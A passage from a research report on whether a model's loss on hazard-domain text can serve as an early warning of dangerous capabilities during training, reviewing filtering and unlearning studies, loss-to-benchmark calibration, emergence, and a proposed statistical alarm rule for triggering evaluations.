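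The paper measures each model's loss on PubMed articles and on the correct answers to medical questions. It calls the second measure task loss, which is the model's average surprise over the tokens of the right answer, given the question. Task loss changes gradually, so it is informative even for models too small to score above chance.

Filtering raised the loss on medical answers about six times as much as the loss on PubMed articles. In the 521-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 1.37 nats on medical answers and 0.23 on PubMed articles. In the 1,030-million-parameter model, the increases were 1.27 and 0.21. This is probably because much of a medical article is ordinary prose, while the answer to a medical question is mostly medicine.

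Removing almost every medical document raised the loss by only 0.2 nats. A developer trying to detect a partial gain in knowledge would be looking for a fraction of that. With an error of 0.02 nats, the full difference would be obvious, but a tenth of it would be undetectable without the same-document comparisons and weighted scores described earlier.

### How small a dose shows

A warning signal also has to respond when the training data contains only a small amount of text from the field. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories, with 466 million tokens in English and 718 million tokens of the same stories in Spanish. They treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove and let some of the Spanish text escape the filter. The loss on held-out Spanish fell quickly when even a few stories got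 through.

They also built a dose curve by training ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. The curve converts a Spanish loss into the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to reach it. One model trained with SGTM had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. That would be about 0.2% of the ordinary model's training text, so the curve could still distinguish doses of that size.

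However, Spanish is an easy case, because a model that has read only English cannot predict even the most common Spanish words and can learn many of them from a few stories. A virology paper is written in the same English as other text, so the model learns much less from the first virology papers in its training set. Shilov and colleagues also point out that losses are not linear, since lowering a loss from 10 to 9, near random guessing, takes far less data than lowering it from 3 to 2. The loss on hazardous English text would start in the lower range, where each reduction takes more data.

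Rathi and Radford varied how much medical text models of up to 521 million parameters saw in training. They randomly flipped some of the filtering classifier's labels, so that the filter kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. When nearly all the labels were correct, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, as measured by the loss. When many labels were already wrong, further errors made little difference. The loss therefore responds most strongly to the first medical text added to the training data, and less to further additions.

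The researchers also tried letting the model read medical text for the first 40% of the run and masking that text from then on. The slowdown was about ten times smaller than with filtering throughout. If a developer removes a hazardous source midway through a run, the loss will therefore probably reflect the earlier exposure for a long time.

None of the experiments measured the smallest dose whose effect on the loss could be distinguished from random variation, which a monitoring programme would need to know. The doses were also large. Biology supplied 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and Shilov and colleagues say a real hazardous field would probably have a smaller share. If such a field supplied one token in 100,000, biology's share would be 3,700 times larger.

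### How far neighbouring fields move

A useful signal should also be specific, so the loss on a control corpus should stay roughly the same when only the model's knowledge of the hazardous field changes. Shilov and colleagues measured this by converting the loss on each group of subjects into effective compute and comparing it with the ordinary model's.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | Culture, geography and history |
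|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| SGTM | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

The weak filter is the clearest test because it removed only articles labelled as biology. It cut effective compute by 95% on biology but by only 7% on neighbouring subjects. The filtered models did better on distant subjects because the researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of their training on the remaining data. A developer who changes the mix of training data partway through a run could see loss on a control corpus fall for the same reason.

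The results for medicine are much less reassuring. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered the training data of their smallest models, the loss on bioRxiv papers, the control, rose 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on PubMed articles, the target. Their filter is one likely reason. To catch 99% of the medical documents, it removed so many others that fewer than half of the documents it dropped were medical. Some of the rest were probably biology.

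Subtracting a control loss from the loss on a hazard corpus can make a model that learned less about a domain appear to have learned more. One 113-million-parameter model, trained with filtering and suppression, had a loss 0.47 nats higher than the ordinary model on PubMed and 0.57 nats higher on non-medical biology. The gap between its medical and biology losses was 0.10 nats narrower than in the ordinary model. A developer would normally read a narrower gap as progress specific to medicine, but this model had learned less medicine. It would be better to look at each loss separately and to include a distant control as well as a near one.

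Loss on questions separated medicine from biology better than loss on articles did. At 1,030 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 nats for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. Filtering also had a specific effect in protein models, as measured by tests rather than text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a clear gap on viral assays and almost none on non-viral ones after filtering out viral data.

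### Relearning speed as a second reading

A high loss can mean that a model never learned a field, or that something has disturbed its output while most of the knowledge remains. The second often happens after post-hoc unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. All three studies compared filtering with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes the model so that text from the target field pushes its internal activations in a random direction, while its activations on other text stay about the same.

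In one of Rathi and Radford's comparisons, RMU left the model with a loss of 10.73 nats on medical text, about three times the loss after token removal and close to the 11.5 nats of random guessing among 100,000 tokens. Ignorance of medicine alone could not explain a loss that high, because even a model that has never read a medical paper can predict "the" and "of". When the RMU model was fine-tuned on medical articles, its loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, whereas the loss of the filtered models fell gradually.

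A second measurement is the number of tokens a model needs to recover its knowledge of a field. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on text from the field and counts the tokens until its loss on separate held-out text matches that of an ordinary model. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology. The model needed 13 million biology tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after the strict filter or SGTM. The whole training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the RMU model needed less than a tenth of that amount, while the others needed more than 60%.

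Glarou and Jaggi ran the same kind of test on PubMed and also recorded how the medical answers changed. The table shows their results at 521 million parameters, with all losses relative to the ordinary model.

| Training | PubMed loss before fine-tuning | Loss on medical answers before | PubMed tokens needed to match the ordinary model | Loss on medical answers at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
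| Filtering | +0.23 | +1.37 | 0.12 million | +1.54 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +3.28 | +5.35 | 0.16 million | +1.63 |
| Filtering with suppression | +11.10 | +5.33 | 1.58 million | +2.32 |

RMU raised PubMed loss 14 times as much as filtering alone did, but the model needed only 1.4 times as many tokens to recover, so most of the extra loss was easy to reverse. The effect of suppression during pretraining lasted longer. At 1,030 million parameters, the model needed 20 times as many tokens to recover as it did after filtering, but this was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the tokens processed in pretraining.

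In the first row, the filtered model matched the ordinary model's loss on PubMed articles after about three fine-tuning updates, but its loss on medical answers had not improved. Three updates cannot have replaced the medical knowledge it missed in pretraining. It probably learned the format of PubMed articles, such as their headings, citations and stock phrases, which neither model had seen much of on educational web pages. A fall of 0.23 nats on a specialist corpus can therefore come from familiarity with the format. The same thing could happen with a hazard corpus made of journal articles if the developer added a large batch of harmless journal articles to the training data. Loss on a control corpus from the same kind of journal should then fall too, which would reveal the cause.

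Familiarity with the format may also explain why the filtered models in the Wikipedia experiment needed hundreds of times more tokens to recover than those in the PubMed one. Wikipedia's biology articles look like its other articles, so the models had little to learn from fine-tuning except biology. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that recovered the loss fastest, and a less careful search would have made every model look more resistant. Token counts from different studies are not comparable, so a developer would need to run the test the same way on every model.

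Relearning speed is mainly useful after a developer has tried to remove or suppress a model's knowledge. In an ordinary pretraining run, a high loss on the hazard corpus more likely means that the model has not learned the material. After unlearning, a high loss alone would be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and a short fine-tuning run on a copy of the model would better show how easily the model could recover it.

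### Small models and harmless fields

All three studies used loss partly because their models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities to be informative. Shilov and colleagues say that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks and cannot prove that a dangerous ability is gone. The experiments do not show how much the loss on text about pathogens or software exploits would change as a model became useful to an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* did study hazardous biology in a much larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, but measured its knowledge with questions.

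The results could change with model size. Rathi and Radford found that the difference in medical loss between filtered and ordinary models grew with size, which is encouraging for a monitor. But they also suggest that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses. A dose curve from a small model would then underestimate what a large one learns from the same text. The evidence from the largest models in each study is also limited, since Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of theirs only once and varied only the fine-tuning.

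A more basic difference from a warning system is that the researchers changed the model's knowledge mainly by changing what it read, and the loss responded to that. In a frontier run, the developer might keep much the same training data as for the previous model and train a larger model for longer. Any new ability in virology might then come from better use of the same papers, or from better reasoning across biology. The closest evidence is the ordinary series of models in each study. Loss on medical or biological text fell as those models grew, but general progress alone would also have lowered it.

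## How well loss on a domain predicts test scores in it

Even if a falling loss reflects growing knowledge, a loss of 2.3 nats on virology papers does not by itself indicate whether a model would pass a virology exam. Researchers calibrate the loss by measuring both loss and test scores for many models and fitting a curve through the results. They then use the curve to estimate a new model's score from its loss. The error of the fit is the typical distance between the real scores and the curve. Researchers have fitted such curves for general knowledge, programming and mathematics, but they disagree about the shape of the curve and about whether it holds for models trained on different text.

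### A straight line through 31 models

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks into three areas, measured each model's bits per character (BPC) on text from each area, and fitted a straight line relating BPC to average benchmark scores.

| Area | Text for measuring BPC | Number of benchmarks | Correlation between BPC and average score | Typical error of the line |
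|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Programming | Python code | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |
| All three | All three | 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 points |

A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. The typical error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the models' average squared distance from the line.

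Huang and colleagues published the figures for every model, so it is possible to recover the line for knowledge and common sense:

expected score = 139 − 139 × BPC

(The two coefficients are equal by coincidence.) The line predicts a score of about 56% for a model with 0.60 bits per character. All 19 general-purpose models scored within 3.3 points of the line, but models with nearly the same bits per character could still differ by several points. Llama 2 7B scored 51.1% at 0.612 bits per character, and Mistral 7B scored 57.1% at 0.605.

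If a token is four characters long, a standard error of about 0.02 nats per token, as in the earlier example of a 400-document corpus, would shift the score expected from this line by only about one point. Differences between models matter more. They were even larger in programming, where a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters averaged 43.0% at 0.280 bits per character and Llama 2 with 70 billion averaged 30.4% at 0.287.

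Averaging several benchmarks also hides larger errors on individual ones. The line missed by 2.2 points on TriviaQA, which tests trivia, but by 6.8 points on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. A developer worried about virology may have only one or two suitable tests, so the error would probably be closer to that of a single benchmark. Test scores are also noisy. If a model answers half the questions correctly on a 400-question test, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), or 2.5 points, and Huang and colleagues note that changing the wording of the prompt can shift a score by about two points.

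### Conditions for a good fit

Loss predicts test scores better when the text is similar to the test material. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, measured in bits per character, or general knowledge scores with loss on code. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the correlation was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks, which are closer to the source of the questions. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers worked better than either alone. A test of software exploitation might similarly need a corpus that includes both code and written descriptions of vulnerabilities.

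The corpus also has to be large enough. Huang and colleagues varied the amount of web text from 50,000 to 100 million characters and found that the correlation strengthened up to about 3 million characters, then levelled off. That is roughly 750,000 tokens, or about 100 research papers of 30,000 characters each. The sampling error at that size is about 0.04 nats per token, which would shift the expected score by about 2 points on the knowledge line. This does little harm if the developer calibrates and monitors with the same corpus. A developer who replaces the documents after calibration would have to run the older models on the new documents too.

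A model that has trained on test questions will score higher than its loss suggests. This probably happened with the Qwen models that Huang and colleagues excluded from the mathematics fit. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 58.1% with a loss of 0.415 bits per character, whereas two other models with almost the same loss scored between 42% and 43%. DeepSeek's programming models also consistently scored higher than the fit predicted on two benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suspected that the developers had used private training data similar to the tests, but could not check. A developer who saw such a gap on a hazardous-knowledge test would need to find out whether the model had memorised the questions or had acquired a skill that the loss did not reflect.

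The condition that models be well trained is the biggest problem for an early warning. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained base models because test scores are noisy and uninformative when an ability has barely appeared, and they caution that their findings may not apply to models that lack the abilities being tested. A monitoring programme would start with such models, and scores on some abilities stay near chance until the loss falls below a threshold.

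### A line or a curve

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the programming comparison with newer code models and found no clear linear relationship. They suspected that the tests were part of the problem. Huang and colleagues had used only Python completion tasks, and base models often lose marks for the format of their answers. One small model gave 136 empty answers on a single benchmark. Xuyang and colleagues therefore added tests of repairing, explaining and reasoning about code, and briefly fine-tuned each model on 4,995 examples to teach it the answer format. The same small model then gave only one empty answer.

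With these changes, the logarithm of the score fell in a straight line as BPC rose, with a correlation of −0.956. Each equal reduction in BPC therefore multiplied the score by the same factor, so scores rose faster as the loss got lower. The typical error was 5.7% on public code and 9% on a company's internal code. The fit was worse for individual tasks, especially code repair, and for the database language SQL than for Python. Xuyang and colleagues say the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate scores from BPC. Their paper is a preprint that had not completed peer review.

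The choice between a line and a curve hardly matters within the range of the fitted models, but it can matter enormously beyond it. Huang and colleagues' programming results can illustrate this, although the calculation here is not theirs. Of the 28 models in that comparison, 13 had a BPC above 0.30. Fitting both shapes to those 13 gives

line: score = 99.8 − 234.6 × BPC

curve: score = 1,680 × e^(−13.2 × BPC)

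The typical error is 2.9 points for the line and 2.8 for the curve, so a developer with only these models could not choose between the two fits. The table compares the fits' predictions for two models in the fitted range and two stronger models outside it.

| Model | BPC | Line predicts | Curve predicts | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, 6 billion parameters | 0.351 | 17% | 16% | 17% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.310 | 27% | 28% | 30% |
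| StarCoder2, 7 billion (outside the range) | 0.266 | 37% | 50% | 39% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 33 billion (outside the range) | 0.225 | 47% | 86% | 52% |

Across all 15 stronger models, the straight line's predictions were off by an average of 4 points and the curve's by 16. This does not refute Xuyang and colleagues, who used other models and tests. If a curve like theirs held in a hazardous field, a developer who relied on the line would expect 47% from a model that could score 86%.

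Neither shape can be right everywhere, because the curve passes 100% at about 0.21 bits per character and the line falls below zero at about 0.43. A plausible alternative is an S-shape, in which scores rise slowly at first as loss falls, then steeply, and flatten near the top. The flattening appears in HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. Most of the stronger models scored over 80% on it, and Huang and colleagues attribute its weaker correlation to that ceiling. The two studies may have covered different parts of an S-shaped curve, but no one has shown this.

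### The same loss with different training data

Huang and colleagues compared models from many organisations, yet most of the general-purpose ones were close to a single line. The relationship is much less reliable when the training data differ greatly. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, on separate sources such as blogs, news and community website posts. The models in the main comparison all had 1.3 billion parameters and the same tokenizer, and the researchers measured their perplexity on the same mixed text.

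The model trained on community posts had a perplexity of 171, and one trained on a small mixture of public Korean texts had 226, so the community model's loss was 0.28 nats lower. But on a reading test with a few solved examples in the prompt, the community model gave exactly the right answer 3% of the time, and the other model did so 30% of the time.

Even loss measured in the same field as the test can fail to predict scores. On held-out news, the model trained on news had a loss 0.33 nats lower than the one trained on blogs. But when given solved examples and asked to sort news headlines by topic, the news model scored 14 out of 100 and the blog model 61. Without the examples, they scored 48 and 49. The examples lowered the news model's score, even though it had evidently learned something about news. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the tests, the differences between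 models were much smaller. At least some of the disagreement between loss and scores therefore came from how the test elicited what the models had learned. In such a case, a low loss may be a better guide than a low score to the model's performance after fine-tuning.

Magnusson and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring perplexity could also reverse the result. They ranked six models with 1 billion parameters, which differed in training data, by perplexity on each of 16 text sources and by score on eight tests. For the HellaSwag test, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.77 with C4, a collection of web text, but +0.94 with RedPajama, a broader collection that includes scientific papers and code. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, and Magnusson and colleagues urge caution, partly because the test rankings were themselves unstable. The models' rankings at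 neighbouring checkpoints on the same test had an average correlation of only 0.513.

More recent papers also treat training data as important. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that loss on one text or task predicts loss on another through a power law with a constant offset, and that changing the pretraining data alters this relationship more than anything else. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models with the same perplexity have the same abilities, but only if their pretraining data are the same. It cites evidence that, with the same data, this holds across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers.

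A developer who trains several models on one dataset could use the smaller models to calibrate predictions for the larger one. The developer would have to repeat the calibration after changing the dataset, for example by adding a large collection of scientific papers. Predicting the score at the end of a run also requires a forecast of the final loss, and small errors in the loss grow as the forecast extends further. On the knowledge line, a forecast error of 0.02 bits per character adds 2.8 points to the uncertainty, more than the line's own typical error.

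### Tests that do not follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of models trained on several datasets to see how often test scores follow the loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tests (39%), meaning that they lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, or jumped after a long flat stretch.

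Ten tests appeared in both this study and another one, and on three of them the trend between loss and score had a different shape in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other, possibly because the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer who calibrates on a few similar models could also see no trend and wrongly conclude that the loss is uninformative.

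These results conflict less with those of Huang and colleagues than they first seem to. Huang and colleagues used 12 well-known benchmarks, mostly averaged the scores, and chose models that already had the abilities being tested. Lourie and colleagues looked at each test separately and included those on which models had barely begun to improve. Lourie and colleagues took their tests from existing studies, which may share biases, and they expect better methods to make some of the trends more reliable. For now, a developer has no good reason to assume that a particular test will be among the 39%.

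### Calibration on hazardous knowledge

No published study appears to fit a curve relating loss on a hazard corpus to scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, although one may exist, and some developers may have fitted one privately. The filtering studies paired loss with test scores only in medicine and on small models, and *Deep Ignorance* did not pair its biothreat scores with loss on biothreat text. A developer who saw a loss of 2.3 nats on a virology corpus would therefore have no published way to convert it into a test score.

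A useful calibration study would need at least 20 or 30 base models, with scores ranging from chance to near expert level. One group should share the same training data and differ only in size and length of training. Another should have the same size but different amounts of text from the hazardous field, because changes in training data most often break the relationship between loss and test scores. Researchers who train small models themselves also need to tune the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). In the 2026 experiments by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, trying 16 combinations of settings per model size was too few to reveal a reliable trend between size and loss, but 256 gave an accurate one.

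The researchers should fix the corpus before they see any scores and match its topics to those of the test. Three million characters would be a sensible minimum, with the loss also recorded separately for each topic. The test needs many questions, since even 1,000 leave a standard error of about 1.6 points for a model that gets half right. It should include free answers as well as multiple-choice questions, and each model should take it both before and after a short round of fine-tuning on the answer format. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the scale should start at 25%:

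score above chance = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

On this scale, a model that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

A warning system would always be predicting the score of a model stronger than those it was calibrated on, so the analysis should hold out the strongest models, fit a line, an exponential curve and an S-shaped curve to the rest, and compare the predictions with the strongest models' actual scores. Randomly chosen test models would be much easier to predict, because most would fall within the fitted range.

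The researchers would also have to show that loss on the hazard corpus predicts the test score better than loss on ordinary text does, because general progress alone could produce a strong correlation. If loss on ordinary scientific text predicted the virology score with an error of 4 points and loss on the hazard corpus with an error of 3.8, the hazard corpus would add almost nothing, and a developer could avoid the risk of assembling it. If the errors were 4 and 2, the case for using it would be much stronger, particularly if the advantage was largest for models of the same size trained on different amounts of virology text.

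Researchers could first try the procedure in medicine, where the exams are public and the articles are harmless. That would test the method and show how many models it takes, but the resulting curve would apply only to medicine. A developer would still need to fit separate curves for virology and software exploitation. It would also need to refit them for each new generation of models, since the straight line from the 2024 study did not fit the newer code models a year later.

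## How early the warning comes and when to raise an alarm

The fitted curves relating loss to test scores come mostly from finished models. A developer in the middle of a training run also needs to know how far in advance the loss will signal a rise in scores. The best evidence on this comes from researchers who tested the same models repeatedly during training.

### Four tests that stayed at chance

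Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 times per run, and ran 12 tests on them.

On eight of the tests, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, scores improved steadily from the start as the training loss fell. The four harder tests were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to climb. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against training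 compute instead of loss, the three models no longer followed a single curve.

The loss kept falling while MMLU accuracy stayed at 25%, which is encouraging for an early warning. Rathi and Radford also relied on the loss for models that were too weak for medical exams. Even their models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the exams when trained on ordinary web pages instead of educational ones. The smallest model took roughly 1/900 of the compute of the largest, so only the loss was informative over a wide range of compute.

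The same results also show why a developer cannot read the date of a new ability off the loss curve. Du and colleagues describe the four hard tests with a simple rule:

score above chance = 0 while L ≥ η, and f(L) once L < η

L is the loss, η (eta) is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. If the loss of every model a developer has trained is above η, all the scores are zero, and the developer can't estimate η or f from them. Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 from the scores of models whose loss had already fallen below it. They also say that larger models may or may not have further thresholds.

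Another developer could not reuse the number 2.2, because it is the average loss on one mixture of training text with one tokenizer, and Du and colleagues caution against comparing such values between mixtures. It is also the loss on general text, so the study does not show what the loss on a hazard corpus would be when an ability appears. Even two models with the same loss on the same kind of text can differ in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on other languages, including Basque. They trained one version only on the new language and another also on some English. The two versions had almost identical perplexities on the new language, but their test scores differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version trained with English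 gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the other never made that jump.

A developer who knows the threshold only approximately still faces a wide range of dates on which the ability could appear. On the invented reference curve from earlier, L = 1.5 + C^(−0.1), a model reaches a loss of 2.25 after about 18 units of compute and 2.15 after about 74. If the threshold lies between those losses, the ability could appear anywhere in that fourfold range of compute.

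### Whether abilities really arrive suddenly

How much warning a developer can hope for depends partly on whether these jumps in ability are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, which can make steady improvement look sudden.

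In an example from Berti and colleagues' survey, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Suppose that each answer has three digits and that the models get each digit right independently. Their success rates per digit would then be the cube roots of these scores, or 22%, 43% and 93%, which rise much more evenly. If all-or-nothing scoring explained every jump, loss would be an excellent warning signal, because it gives partial credit at every token.

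Du and colleagues tested the explanation on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. These were the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Both began to show real improvement only below the same threshold. The Brier score started falling earlier, but it can fall without the model learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and it would score 0.75 if it instead put 25% on each of the four options.

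They make a similar objection to the loss on correct answers, which other researchers had found to fall smoothly. The loss on wrong answers can fall at the same time, as the model learns what answers generally look like. In the work they cite, the two losses separated only at the end of training. Part of an early fall in loss on a hazard corpus might likewise come from the model learning what such text generally looks like, not the hazardous facts in it. A developer could check by pairing some passages with copies that contain a factual error and tracking whether the model comes to assign the true version a higher probability.

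A test's format can also delay a rise in scores. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), MMLU scores jump once a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format. In that case the model had some of the knowledge earlier, and the loss may have been a more accurate measure of what it knew. But this does not explain all of Du and colleagues' results. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format, rose from the start, and scores on GSM8K, which has no multiple-choice options, began to rise at about the same loss as those on MMLU.

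Chance can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly reset the final layers of two small models, 80 times for each mixture of training data, and continued training. Near the threshold, the runs split into successes and failures. Berti and colleagues report that the split remained under a continuous measure, while the probability of success rose smoothly with scale. A developer could therefore estimate the probability that a run of a given size acquires an ability, but could not predict whether a particular run will.

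Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same unpredictability in timing. They studied Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. In simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in runs that differed only in their starting point. It came earlier on average in larger models, so a forecast based on small reference models would tend to predict that an ability will appear later than it does.

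For these tasks, even the loss on the correct answer gave little warning. The average over a whole hazard corpus should fall more smoothly, because the jumps come at different times. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect some lead time. It describes a small model that had to pick out one of several sequences it had seen and resume it. The model learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier than it learned to restart the right one. Checkpoints of OLMo, a public language model, showed the same order in a translation task, performing better on the second token of the answer than on the first. Predicting a virology paper mostly requires continuing text, since the preceding text establishes the subject. Producing the right procedure from a bare request also requires starting correctly, which a model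 may learn later.

The loss on a rare subject can change abruptly. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them, and the loss on validation text showed the same transition. The critical share was smaller for larger models. A hazardous field supplies a tiny share of web text, so the loss on text from that field might reflect little more than general knowledge for several generations of models and then drop quickly in a slightly larger one.

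*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. Whether or not they are sudden, an alarm that depended on forecasting the exact point of a jump would be fragile. It is safer to react to unexpected progress and also to test on a schedule.

### An alarm rule

For each hazard corpus, the developer first fits a reference curve to earlier runs, which gives the expected loss at every checkpoint of the new run. The developer uses the same documents throughout and compares runs at the same fraction of their length. If the new run uses a different mix of training data, the developer should first train a few small models on that mix.

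The next step is to find out how far ordinary runs stray from the curve. The developer can leave out each earlier run in turn, predict its losses from the others, and record the errors. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Then an ordinary run has a 1% chance of measuring more than 2.33 standard deviations below the reference at any given checkpoint:

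margin = 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.047 nats

The first trigger is a loss more than this margin below the reference. If the control loss has also dropped, the model is probably improving generally, which is still a reason to test it.

A model that follows the reference exactly would never set off this trigger, however capable it became. The rule therefore needs a second trigger based on the level of the loss. The developer converts the hazard loss to effective compute and runs a full evaluation whenever this reaches four times the value for the last model it fully evaluated. METR's template uses the same fourfold interval, but here it applies to hazardous text alone.

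After either trigger, the developer should run a full capability evaluation. It should first spend a day or so ruling out contamination and measurement errors, then briefly train a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions and evaluate that copy. It should decide in advance whether the main run will pause during the evaluation, because people under pressure to finish a model are poorly placed to decide. Under METR's template, a company should halt frontier development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting an evaluation, that its security matches the model's abilities. The company should also have a written argument, approved by an outside party, that the next increase in scale will not carry a model past a danger threshold without the necessary protections. A hazard loss curve could be part of the evidence for that argument.

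### False alarms and lost time

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but the developer checks many times. With 5 hazard corpora and 20 checkpoints, there are 100 checks. If their errors are independent,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

On average, an ordinary run would set off one false alarm. Hillebrandt noticed this and suggested a statistical correction for repeated testing. The simplest correction is to use a wider margin, which delays the warning.

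The table shows the trade-off with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The fourth column is for a model that starts to learn hazardous material faster than expected, so that its loss falls a further 0.01 nats below the reference at each checkpoint. The last column gives the effective compute on hazardous text at which the alarm would go off, as a multiple of the last evaluated model's. It is based on the invented reference curve and a run that has used twice the compute of that model, which had a hazard loss of 2.30.

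| False-alarm rate per check | Chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks | Margin in nats | Checkpoints until the alarm | Effective compute at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 0.033 | 4 | 3.1 times |
| 1% | 63% | 0.047 | 5 | 3.8 times |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.062 | 7 | 4.7 times |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.074 | 8 | 5.7 times |

In a 100-day run with a checkpoint every five days, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would delay the warning by three checkpoints, or 15 days. If the gap opened half as fast, the delay would be five checkpoints. These are typical figures, since random error can make an alarm earlier or later. When the true gap equals the margin, the alarm goes off only about half the time.

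The errors in a real run would not be independent. A reference curve that is slightly too high for one corpus is likely to be too high at all 20 checkpoints. If the errors on each corpus were perfectly correlated, there would be only five separate checks, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 5%. The real figure should lie between 5% and 63%, and the developer can estimate it by applying the rule to old runs that turned out to be ordinary.

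Requiring two consecutive readings beyond the 1% margin would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1% if errors were independent, and would delay the alarm by only about one checkpoint. But it would help little if the reference curve were wrong, because both readings would share the same error.

The 1% margin seems a reasonable starting point for a developer that can accept one unnecessary evaluation per run. Missing a real jump would probably be worse, and a quick check for contamination or measurement errors would rule out some of the false alarms. A developer whose evaluations take months would need a wider margin or fewer corpora.

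### What starts an evaluation now

Developers' published policies mostly rely on compute, elapsed time and the results of earlier tests. Anthropic's original policy came closest to the rule above. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the 2024 revision, the company had promised to test for more dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months. The revision kept the fourfold threshold but extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. Under the revision, Anthropic would also "routinely" check whether a comprehensive assessment was due, which the commentary criticized as too vague.

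The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy now has separate parts for a roadmap of safety goals and for Risk Reports, including their timing and external review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in version 3.0 to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. A report on that schedule can assess a model thoroughly, but a training run may start and finish between two reports.

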